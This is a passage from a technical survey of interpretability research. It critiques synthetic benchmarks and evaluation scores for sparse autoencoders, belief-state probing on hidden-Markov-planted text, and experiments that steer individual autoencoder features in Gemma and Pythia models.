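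Earlier synthetic tests often had fewer than ten independent concepts. This one adds hierarchy, correlation and superposition, which researchers expect in real networks. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees containing 10,880 of the concepts. A concept such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and at most one of several siblings can be active at a time. To make some concepts tend to occur together, the program draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one for each concept, and activates a concept if its number exceeds a threshold. Superposition arises because 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. The absolute cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions.

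Knowing the planted directions allows an autoencoder to be scored in ways that are impossible for a real model. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each feature with a different planted direction, choosing the pairs that maximise the total absolute cosine, and averages the cosines of the pairs. Uniqueness matches each feature to its closest planted direction, then divides the number of different directions matched by the number of features. If three features are all closest to "dog", that direction counts once. The F1 score treats each feature as a detector for its closest concept.

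Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts, because they assume the same is true of autoencoders for real models. They compared five designs. The standard one uses the sparsity penalty described earlier. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 features must each reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the early features to represent general concepts. Matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

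The Matryoshka design had the best MCC and F1 scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but its reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well and fell between the two. For all designs, allowing more active features raised recall and lowered precision.

Linear probes trained on the true labels did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts. A supervised estimate is therefore close to the truth in this setting, as expected when the labels are exact and every concept is a direction by construction. Each probe had a decision threshold chosen to maximise F1, whereas any autoencoder feature above zero counted as active, so the gap between 0.974 and 0.88 does not only measure what the autoencoders failed to learn. Choosing a threshold for each feature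 in the same way might close part of the gap.

The matching pursuit result is the most informative because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could vary its likely cause, the overlap between concept directions. They kept the number of concepts fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions producing more overlap. As overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well, but matching pursuit reconstructed them better even as its MCC and F1 fell. When directions overlap more, many combinations of wrong directions add up to nearly the right vector, and a more flexible search finds more of these combinations. A researcher studying a real model would have seen only the improved reconstruction, because measuring MCC and F1 requires knowing the true concepts.

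### Good reconstruction without the planted directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler model and got a more extreme result. The study planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated them independently, with 20 active at a time on average. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the planted data. A planted direction counted as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

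When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, and the other two also recovered almost none. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 features for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent. This is surprising because the number of active concepts varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which should favour a design that lets the number of features vary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit makes training less likely to settle on other solutions.

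They then made some concepts thousands of times more common than others, as in real data. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them for the most common concepts. A rare concept contributes little to the average error, so an autoencoder can leave out thousands of them with almost no increase in that error.

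Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is realistic because its ratio of concepts to dimensions, 32, matches that of autoencoders in practice. But the difficulty depends more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and its closest neighbour among 3,200 is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Suppose that the 20 active concepts all have strength 1, and that we detect each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. An active concept then scores about 1, while the score of an absent concept varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent concepts therefore score above 1, twice the number of active concepts. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench, ignoring hierarchy and correlation, gives a standard deviation of 0.21, and an absent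 concept would score above 1 in about one activation in 50.

The test therefore has simple statistics, but its directions are very crowded. Realistic models have many more dimensions, so a more realistic setting would not necessarily be harder, although Korznikov and colleagues expect it to be. The experiment does show that an autoencoder with the right size and sparsity can explain two thirds of the variance while missing nearly every true direction. TopK's success shows that the directions could be found.

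Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again came first. With a limit of 100 active features, the average cosine between a planted direction and its closest feature was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best of their five designs, which did not include TopK. The two groups used different measures of recovery and different training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adapted some of their settings to the synthetic data, including a modified loss that reduced the number of inactive Matryoshka features. The ranking of designs is therefore unsettled, even with the same planted directions.

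### Autoencoders with random parts

Real activations have no planted directions to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder scores when part of it cannot learn. They trained three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions stay fixed at random values. In the second, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder weights stay random, so training changes only the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active.

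They trained the autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them on four measures. Besides explained variance, these were the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, success at causal editing, and interpretability. The editing test exchanges feature values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to change one fact (the country) without changing others (the language people speak). For interpretability, one language model describes a feature from examples and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were:

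| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained version scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the version whose decoder stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current measures can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

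The word "match" is too strong. The abstract's figures of 0.69 for classification and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines, and neither does well on both. The paper's significance tests cover two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. In these tests, the fully trained autoencoders were better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. The editing comparison is uninformative in two of the three layers. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and most baselines scored 0.49.

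The baselines are also less random than they sound. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any feature, but this excludes only a close match. The freedom to move also makes a large difference to reconstruction. Uniformly random directions that cannot move explain 0.43 of the variance. Allowing them to move down to a cosine of 0.8 raises this to 0.79, 84 per cent of the way to the fully trained value.

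In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder can still learn which texts activate each feature, and the classification and interpretability tests use only those activations. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Its classification and interpretability scores did not change beyond noise, while its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. When Chanin randomized the whole autoencoder, keeping the average number of active features the same, accuracy with five features fell from 0.86 to 0.74 and the interpretability score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. These scores do respond to learning, but an accuracy of 0.74 from random weights could still look good to someone who compares it with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

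The random-encoder version is therefore the most relevant baseline for classification. Its accuracy was 0.08 lower, although training had almost no influence on what activated its features. Among 73,728 random features, some will correlate with almost any label. A feature that predicts a label moderately well is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the concept, so a researcher should first check how well the best random feature predicts the same label.

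### Do the usual scores track true quality?

Researchers can also use planted directions to test the scores themselves. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, with five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and compared their scores on common benchmarks with their MCC and F1. A benchmark that measures quality should rank the autoencoders in roughly the same order as MCC and F1 do. Chanin measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

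Three of the scores could be adapted to planted data. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe trained on a few selected features, like the probes of Kantamneni and colleagues. Targeted probe perturbation starts with a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It zeroes the features that matter most for one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the others'. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It removes the features most associated with the source of the bias, in this case gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

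Chanin replaced the professions and genders with planted concepts. A probing task could be to detect one concept or a combination, such as concept 17 together with concept 1,098, and the related classes became groups of four siblings in the hierarchy. As a control, some tasks involved concepts outside the 4,096 most common, which the autoencoders were presumably too small to represent. A good score should not depend on these. The correlations with MCC for 1, 4 and 16 features in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 in the other two tests, were:

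| Score | Fewest features | Middle | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations that include rare concepts | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks quality reasonably well. Its main weakness is that it stops distinguishing between autoencoders once they are fairly good. With 16 features, almost all the autoencoders detected single concepts with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

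Targeted probe perturbation has no relation to MCC at its usual setting of 10 features. It also correlates more strongly with quality on the control tasks, where it shouldn't correlate at all. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 features, but its ranking reverses when it removes more. Even with 10, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the planted directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect autoencoder represents the unwanted concept with a single feature, so removing nine more can only do damage, while an autoencoder that spreads the concept over ten features benefits from all ten removals.

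Some of the evidence against these two scores comes from a real language model rather than synthetic data. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them repeatedly during training. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. Repeating the perturbation test on one unchanged autoencoder with different random seeds also gave very different results. With 10 features, the standard deviation was 39 per cent of the average score, compared with 0.2 per cent for the version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

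The remaining scores are more useful for comparing very different autoencoders than for comparing similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction, which can improve even when the features do not.

The synthetic results also depend on how the concepts activate. In one variant of SynthSAEBench, the strengths of active concepts varied more, and the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC was 0.90. In another, concepts were active 1.5 times as often, and the correlation was −0.10. Each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders, so neither is precise. Sparse probing remained well correlated with MCC in both variants, but it became sensitive to the control concepts, with correlations of about 0.7.

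### When the exact posterior is known

We can plant directions in activations to test whether an autoencoder finds them, but this doesn't show what a network learns to represent in its activations. To study that, we have to train the network on data with a known hidden variable. If the data-generating process is simple enough, we can also calculate the posterior that an ideal reader would have over that variable at each token.

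A hidden Markov model is such a process. It has a hidden state that changes at random from one token to the next, and each state makes some tokens more likely than others. Let T_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j. The posterior b_t after token x_t follows from the previous one:

b_t(j) ∝ Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) T_ij p(x_t | j)

Suppose there are two states, each of which persists with probability 0.95, and the reader assigns probability 0.9 to the first. Before the next token, that probability falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, because the state may have changed. If the token is three times as likely in the second state as in the first, the posterior for the first becomes 0.86 / (0.86 + 3 × 0.14), or 0.67.

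In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on tokens from such processes. They found that the activations linearly encode this posterior, which they call a belief state, according to Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026). A later paper by Shai and colleagues reports that a network trained on several such processes at once encodes a posterior for each in a nearly separate set of directions. In both studies, the training data came entirely from the hidden processes, so it is uncertain whether a network would also track one hidden variable among the many that influence ordinary text.

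For one test, Jerpelea planted a variable in text written by the language model Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. A Markov chain determined which direction was active. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the chain stayed at the same direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbours. The documents read roughly like ordinary web text.

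One can still compute the exact posterior by running the steered model with each of the eight directions and measuring how probable each makes the next token. This requires the next token to depend only on the visible text and the current direction. Jerpelea therefore recomputed the model's stored results for earlier tokens at every step, so that past steering could affect later tokens only through the text.

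Jerpelea then trained a smaller network, with 110 million parameters, on the documents alone, and fitted a linear map from its activations to the posterior. On new documents, the map explained 49 per cent of the variance in the posterior at the best layer. The state with the highest probability under the map was the true one 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal reader who knew the steered model and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

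Most of this success requires no knowledge of the ring. Jerpelea trained a control network on text in which the active direction could change to any of the other seven, and its activations explained 41 per cent of the variance in the same posterior. Each of the eight directions leaves traces in the text, and a network that has learned to recognise them can identify the current state after enough tokens. The first network's extra 8 percentage points are more specific evidence that it had learned how the states follow one another. The two networks performed equally well before the first change of state in a document, when knowledge of the ring is useless.

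A supervised map also identified the state more often than chance in a network trained on text without any steering. The hidden variable did not exist in that network's training data, which makes this an even clearer case than that of Ravichander and colleagues, who recovered tense from encoders that didn't need it. A supervised map can find a variable that a network has never encountered, because the variable correlates with things the network did learn.

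The ring also appears to have shaped the network's activations. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create the pattern. A ring in the correct order accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between the eight averages. The correct order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ring orders, but its fit was unremarkable in both control networks.

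### Posteriors or log-posteriors?

The belief-state experiments fit a linear map to the probabilities p(z | x), whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem is about the logarithms of those probabilities. As before, this slight difference matters most near certainty.

The earlier example with one token typical of each state suggests when to expect posteriors in the last layer and when to expect log-posteriors. Suppose each token is 1.1 times as frequent in its own state as in the other. Raising the probability of the first state from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the log-odds between the tokens by 0.076, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.017. Both increases are about 0.19 times the change in probability, so the token log-odds are nearly linear in the posterior. If they were linear in the log-posteriors, the second increase would be slightly larger than the first. So when tokens reveal a concept only weakly,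 the last layer should contain something closer to the posterior itself. This applies to Jerpelea's variable, because a token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about it (a factor of 1.1 in the odds corresponds to about 0.1). Because the variable is planted, this can be tested directly by fitting linear maps to both the posteriors and the log-posteriors.

### How far the results carry over

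Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound. They argue that an autoencoder that fails when every concept is a direction has little chance of succeeding on a real model, where some concepts may not be directions. This holds only if the planted data are no harder than real activations in other respects, such as overlap, the number of missing features or the frequency of rare concepts. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right values of these properties for a language model. A failure on planted data shows that a method can go wrong even when the linear representation hypothesis holds, but not that it goes wrong on a real model for the same reason.

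SynthSAEBench also argues that its synthetic data is realistic because it reproduces patterns known from language models, such as the advantage of probes over autoencoder features and the good scores of Matryoshka autoencoders despite poor reconstruction. Tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 datasets independently support the first pattern. The second relies on SAEBench, a suite of scores for real models. Chanin's later audit found two of those scores unreliable, partly by comparing them with the concepts planted in SynthSAEBench. If agreement with SAEBench is a reason to trust the synthetic data, the same data can't provide fully independent evidence against SAEBench. The falling scores during training on Gemma don't have this problem, because Gemma is a real language model.

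The TopK results show how hard it is to check whether a synthetic result transfers to real activations. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real activations, TopK autoencoders with random parts remained competitive with fully trained ones, and concluded that TopK's success on planted directions was an artefact of the simple setting. But they also argue that the usual measures can't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features. This weakens their conclusion, because similar scores on those measures then can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

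Both activation benchmarks also assume that an absent concept contributes nothing to the activations. This is wrong if a real model's activations are linear in log-posteriors. A concept's log-odds are −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001, so the activations would keep changing even when the concept is almost certainly absent. If the activations are linear in the posteriors, the two cases differ by only 0.009 and the assumption is nearly correct. Planted sparse directions may therefore be a fair model of a network's activations for some concepts but not others, depending on how plainly individual tokens reveal the concept.

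## Does a feature that matches a concept also control it?

Suppose an autoencoder has a feature that is active only on past-tense text. The feature would do well in most comparisons with labels or planted concepts. But someone who wants the model to write in the past tense needs to know what happens when the feature changes. The feature might become active after "drove" without influencing the next verb. Or increasing it might change the tense and also make the text more cheerful. To find out, we have to edit the feature and look at the output.

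### Editing one feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation is (3.0, 1.2) and the encoder finds two active features in it. The past-tense feature has strength 2 and decoder direction (1, 0.2), and the storytelling feature has strength 1 and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). Decoding these strengths gives 2 × (1, 0.2) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 1.0), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.2). To remove the past-tense feature, we set its strength to 0 and decode again, which gives (0.8, 0.6). Then we add the error back and pass (1.0, 0.8) to the next layer.

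The result is the original activation minus 2 × (1, 0.2). When we add the error back, editing a feature is therefore the same as steering along its decoder direction, and the encoder only determines how far to move. Any information about tense that the autoencoder failed to capture also stays in the activation as part of the error, so the model may still have access to the tense after we remove the feature.

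A change in the output can have causes other than the concept, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list four controls for them. The simplest is a null edit, which runs the whole procedure without changing any feature. If the procedure adds the reconstruction error back, the output should be exactly the same as before. If the decoded vector replaces the activation, the null edit measures the damage from reconstruction alone.

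Another control is an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction, since any large enough edit will change the output somehow. A random direction is a lenient control, because in thousands of dimensions it hardly overlaps with any direction that affects the later layers. A different feature from the same dictionary is a stricter one. Researchers can set the feature only to values it takes on ordinary text, so that the edit does not push the activation far outside its usual range. They can also measure whether the edit changes concepts it should not affect.

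A negative result can also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that removing a feature the network uses may change nothing, because the network may have several routes for the same information.

### Four planted concepts at once

Mueller and colleagues tested matching and control on the same features. The four concepts in their grammar have 11 values in all: two each for voice and tense, three for sentiment (positive, neutral and negative) and four for domain (news, science, fantasy and other). They correlated two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by oversampling the training sentences that have both. They trained several types of autoencoder on the activations of two frozen models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations.

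Their mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares activations with labels, whereas the one in *SynthSAEBench* compares directions. For each of the 11 values, they found the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with that value on the training sentences, then remeasured the correlation on the test sentences. They averaged the results within each concept and then across the four concepts. For comparison, they did the same with the logits of linear probes, one per value.

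The probes had a clearly higher MCC than the autoencoders unless the training correlation exceeded 0.9. This is partly because a probe can combine the whole activation, while an autoencoder's MCC is based on a single feature per value. Scores held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then fell for both the probes and SpADE, an autoencoder design that relies on weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. Sparse shift autoencoders, which reconstruct differences between activations, kept their scores even at a correlation of 1. This result is hard to explain, because two values that always occur together cannot be separated using the data alone.

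To diagnose the autoencoders' low MCC, they trained classifiers to predict the concepts from all features together and computed how important each feature was for each concept. Four scores summarise the results:

| Score | Definition | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 1 minus the entropy of a feature's importance across concepts | each feature matters for one concept |
| Completeness | 1 minus the entropy of a concept's importance across features | each concept depends on one feature |
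| Informativeness | accuracy of a classifier that uses all features | the features contain the concept |
| Explicitness | 1 minus the normalised area under the curve of loss against classifier capacity | a simple classifier is enough |

If the entropies are scaled to a maximum of 1, a feature that matters equally for two of the four concepts has a disentanglement of 0.5. Tense has a completeness of 0.67 if it depends equally on 10 of 1,000 features, and 0 if it depends equally on all of them.

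Every type of autoencoder had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low completeness. So a typical feature mattered for only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes limited to a small number of features usually stopped improving at about ten, though with standard ReLU autoencoders they were still improving at 10 to 50. This resembles the over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues found for the order of names.

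Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering might be too weak to change the target concept but would not affect the other concepts much. However, all four scores measure how features vary with labels on unedited text, so a feature could score perfectly and still have no effect on later layers.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

For each value, Mueller and colleagues took the feature with the highest correlation, set it to five times its maximum on the training data, and restored the reconstruction error. They then used a second set of probes, trained on the model's final layer, to estimate how the log-odds of all 11 values had changed. Let E_ij be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. Two ratios summarise the results:

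selectivity of feature i = |E_ii| / Σ_j |E_ij|

independence of value i = |E_ii| / Σ_j |E_ji|

The sums leave out all values of the same concept, because raising the log-odds of past tense should lower those of present tense. Selectivity is high if the past-tense feature affects little besides tense. Independence is high if the features for other concepts have little effect on past tense. Both can exceed 1. The averages were:

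| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

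Steering raised the log-odds of the target but also changed many unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that correlational scores do not predict whether a feature can steer selectively. Some features were much more selective than average, with a selectivity of up to 1.29.

The averages make the features look less selective than they are because each ratio divides by a sum. The denominator for a past-tense feature sums the changes in nine values of other concepts. If the feature's selectivity is 0.3, those nine values change 3.3 times as much as past tense in total, but only 0.37 times as much on average. A feature that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the concept, and all the averages are well above that. Adding more concepts to the test would lower the scores even if the features stayed the same.

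Correlations in the training data do not seem to be the main cause of the mixing. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the selectivity of TopK features for Pythia but raised it for Gemma.

### When another probe measures the outcome

The values of E_ij come from probes, so they may contain the probes' errors as well as the effects of steering. If steering changes the final activation by a vector Δ, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·Δ. Training determines w poorly along directions in which activations on ordinary text hardly vary, because the weights there have little effect on the probe's accuracy. Setting a feature to five times its maximum could move the activation a long way in such a direction, and a sentiment probe's score might then change a lot without a corresponding change in the model's output.

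Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, and inferred that the probes aren't responsible for the mixing. But they measured this accuracy on unsteered text, so the probes could still make errors on steered activations. Klerings and colleagues also used a probe to evaluate their steering of tense, and *Stories in Space* used probes to track changes in a model's beliefs.

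Using the model's own output avoids this problem. For tense, researchers could compare the probabilities of "drove" and "drives" as the next word, or generate whole sentences and determine their tense from the verb forms. Makelov and colleagues similarly checked which name the model predicted after an edit. For longer texts, researchers often need another model to judge the outcome, and it also makes mistakes. But its only input is the text, so an unusual activation cannot directly cause an error.

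### Additive effects can still be mixed

The mixing might occur because features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² (share of variance explained) of at least 0.98 in every condition. They call such features disjoint and take the result to show that the features act on separate subspaces.

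Two features can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose a step along the tense direction raises the log-odds of past tense by 1 and the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.8, while a step along the sentiment direction raises them by 0.2 and 1, respectively. If taking both steps raises them by 1.2 and 1.8, the effects are additive, but each feature still changes both concepts. This can happen even when the two directions are at right angles, because the effects depend on how the later layers respond to each direction.

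Additivity does not show that the subspaces are separate. If the later layers respond linearly, the effects of two features add up even when both have the same direction, so a high R² is evidence that the response is nearly linear. For the sparse shift autoencoders, it may not be evidence of anything, because the autoencoders and the probes both work on the model's final layer. If both use the same activation, the probe's logit is a linear function of the edit and the R² has to be 1.

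Overlapping directions are still one cause of mixing, and Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce this overlap. If the model reads feature k by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction d_k, then adding δ times d_j to the activation changes that reading by δ(d_k·d_j). They prove an upper bound on the resulting output error, and this bound grows with the average squared overlap between directions, so they penalized the overlap when training the autoencoder. They then inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems.

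Miller and colleagues identified 12 features that stand for men's first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. They tested every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the solution contained the new name in 74.9 per cent of cases, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The model solved about as many problems as before. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote a correct solution about Aquaman.

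The names come from generated text, so no probe was involved. The evidence for reduced interference is weaker than the evidence for more accurate swaps. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original solution's wording remained after the edit. The score was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 without one, but the two weaker penalties gave 0.746 and 0.730. As they acknowledge, a name also does not affect the answer to a word problem, so the test does not include concepts that the model uses in its calculations. And because they had adapted the language model to the autoencoder, the experiment shows that a model can be built to allow more isolated edits. It provides less evidence about whether an ordinary model's concepts can change separately.

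### Features that detect and features that produce

Mueller and colleagues chose which features to steer based on their correlation with the concept, but correlation may be the wrong criterion. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which influence what the model writes next.

To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature should promote. They apply the model's final normalisation to the feature's decoder direction and take its dot product with every output vector g(y). The 20 tokens with the largest results are those whose probability would rise most if the later layers passed the direction on unchanged. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which are also on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues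 run the model on "In my experience," with the feature strongly increased. They take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the value without the edit. For a neutral prompt, the value without the edit is close to zero, so calculating the score takes only one run of the model.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

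For example, a feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strongly increasing its activation made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderately increasing its activation produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The difference makes sense because the network predicts the next word. A feature that detects "primary" is useful for predicting "school", so it promotes "school" rather than "primary".

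Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. Arad and colleagues counted how often words from a feature's list appeared in texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Using only features from later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so part of the gain comes from the choice of layer. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of words.

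AxBench provides a more independent test because a language model judges the steered text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the lower scores that AxBench had published for autoencoders. The improvement over the paper's own unfiltered results is 1.9x in layer 20 and 1.2x in layer 31.

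Each concept in this test is paired with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the autoencoder's average score. The published scores for supervised methods still cover all the concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer by any method, the comparison overstates how well the autoencoder does relative to supervised methods.

These scores suit features that stand for particular words. A past-tense feature might slightly raise the probability of thousands of verbs, which would hardly show in a list of 20 tokens. Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing features by the gradient, which estimates how much a feature affects the outcome. This can work for concepts that don't have a short word list.

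### Twenty-two candidates for translation

A feature can also look causal without having much effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that make a model start translating. It built on an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which had tested such features only with English prompts and translations from English.

The researchers used 98 sentences in their search. They kept features that were strongly active at relevant positions in the prompt, such as the token just before the source text. They then set each feature to zero and recorded how the model's internal state changed at the last token. A feature passed if a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variance in these changes. The researchers repeated the search in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. Twenty-two features passed in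 all four settings in each of the two models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature or set it to zero while the model translated 862 other sentences. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A feature that initiates translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. In Gemma 2, only one feature did both in all four settings. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

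This feature also worked in languages that were not used to find it. Across 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese, doubling it always improved the translations and removing it always made them worse. The best feature in Gemma 3 had the expected effects in 22 of the 23 combinations, but doubling it improved the translations less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma 3 already translates better.

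The other 21 features are a good control because they had passed the same search in the same settings. The result for Gemma 3 is less clear than "one feature in each model" suggests. Six of its other features also had effects with the right sign in all four settings, though mostly of less than one point. Another feature, in layer 12, lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points when removed, far more than the chosen feature did. The model clearly depends on this feature, but doubling it also made translations worse, so it doesn't simply turn translation on or off.

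The experiment has several of the controls that Mueller and colleagues' test lacks. Doubling a feature is a modest change compared with setting it to five times its maximum, and the experiment evaluates the translation itself. It does not measure selectivity in the same sense, since COMET only measures whether translation got better or worse. A general improvement in following instructions could also raise the COMET score.

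### Exchanging values between prompts

An interchange intervention replaces a feature's value with its value from another text instead of multiplying it. Suppose we want to test whether a feature represents a city's continent. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value. Then we run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo. If the model now predicts "Asia", the feature affects which continent the model predicts. We then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still predict "French" if the feature represents only the continent.

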